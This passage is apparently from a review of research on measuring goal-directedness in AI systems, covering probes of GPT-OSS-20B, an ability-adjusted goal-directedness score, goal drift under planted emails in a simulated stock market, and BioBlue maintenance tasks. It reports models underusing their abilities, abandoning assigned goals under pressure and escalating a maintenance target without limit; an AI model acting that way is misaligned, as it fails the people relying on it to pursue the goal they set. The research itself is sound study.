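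The same is true of a missile chasing a pilot who can see it. The loop disappears if each responds only to the other's earlier moves, because the pilot is then part of the missile's environment, like the wind. But an analyst would still need to know how the pilot would respond to paths the missile never takes.

More generally, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. MacDermott and colleagues had already accepted that the score depends on the choice of variables. Any two analysts who score the pursuer on the line by its distance to the target will still get 0.37, so the score isn't a matter of opinion, although they may disagree about which distances are worth scoring. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to such measures as practical tools if users state their assumptions, but they would rather study how agents behave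 together in realistic simulations.

They are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then used classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights (the numbers it had learned). The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, though they admit the classifiers may have been unsuitable.

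### Language models with a task to finish

Arghal and colleagues took up this critique and had more success in looking inside a model. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B the task of crossing a grid to reach a fixed square. From the model's internal activity before it began to reason, they could identify about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually locate the goal to within two squares.

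They then compared the agent's moves with this reconstructed map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. Many of the agent's mistakes therefore seem to come from a poor picture of the grid, and a score based only on its moves would have counted them as a lack of goal-directedness. However, the agent's behaviour changed only when they altered the activity in all layers of the network at once, not in a single layer. It is still unclear how the agent uses the information they found.

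The agent could also pursue an intermediate goal. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

Weak performance can also come from a lack of ability, which MEG doesn't separate from a lack of direction. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal:

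goal-directedness = (actual result − random result)/(best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them with an unreliable ruler. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 centimetres on average, and the model could reach 17 if it measured as carefully as it can, but it reaches 16. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. They estimated what a model could do by testing it on each part of the task separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block.

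They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to make full use of its abilities.

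The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. But the method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the separate parts. It also measures only how a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to finish quickly may seem to lack direction when it is pursuing a different goal.

All the main tasks have end-states. In some, the model has to build the tallest tower or the most equal pair of towers. This requires ranking the possible arrangements, but with at most five blocks there is always a best one, and the task ends when the model has built something. In a further test, the tower falls down and the model can rebuild it or give up. This tests persistence after a setback, but the model doesn't have to keep the tower standing. Measuring a single block comes closest to open-ended improvement. Another measurement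 can always improve the estimate, though by less each time, and the model has to decide when to stop. Everitt and colleagues used the number of measurements as a second sign of goal-directedness, but warned that some models repeat an action because they are stuck in a loop.

### Language models with no point at which to stop

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave models goals with no obvious end point. Each model managed investments in a simulated stock market and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received emails and news articles designed to push it towards the other goal, but no instruction to switch.

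Their drift score is the drop, under this pressure, in the share of the budget that a model invests in line with its goal, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift fell significantly when the instructions emphasised that this was the model's only goal.

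In another version, the models had to pursue a temporary goal, such as raising the fund to a set value, before returning to their main one. The longer this first phase lasted, the more the models drifted from their main goal.

Maximising profit has no final state, but the drift score measures a share of the budget rather than the profit itself. A model that puts everything into profitable companies therefore gets a perfect result whether it makes a little money or a lot. The score also measures adherence to an assigned goal rather than goal-directedness in general. A model that abandoned profit and worked just as hard at cutting emissions would have a high drift score, although it would still be pursuing a goal.

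*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested maintenance and open-ended improvement more directly. In the maintenance task, a level changes randomly by −5 to +3 units at each step, and the model decides how much to add. The model loses points if the level is more than 10 units above or below the target. A harder version has two levels to maintain.

In the task closest to the merchant's, the model can add at most 10 units per step to two totals, which start at 110 and 120. Each total can grow without limit, but each extra unit earns less than the one before, and the model loses points if the totals are far apart. Adding 10 to the smaller total earns 8.7 points and makes the totals equal, whereas adding 10 to the larger earns 8.0 points but loses 9 for the gap between them.

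They ran each task ten times, for 100 steps, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which were small models at the time and have since been replaced by far more capable ones. In many runs a model behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong in a systematic way. Sometimes it kept raising a level far beyond its target, and sometimes it neglected one objective while building up the other. In the first case, a maintenance goal had turned into open-ended increase, which would get a perfect score on a test that measured only persistence in an upward direction.

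Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to an optimiser running out of control, but also suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier answers, which they could see in full at every step. They identified the patterns partly by reading the records, which can't show which explanation is right. An experimenter could test this by deleting the earlier answers partway through and leaving the level where it was. A model that had been copying itself should then bring the level back towards the target, while one that had come to aim at a higher level should keep raising it.

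*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, calls for tests based on interventions like this, as part of a research programme to measure, locate and control the goals that AI systems represent. It describes goal-directed systems as ones that encode "preferred states" and pursue them in different contexts. A preferred state need not be a final one, so such tests could also cover the goal of keeping something at a certain level.
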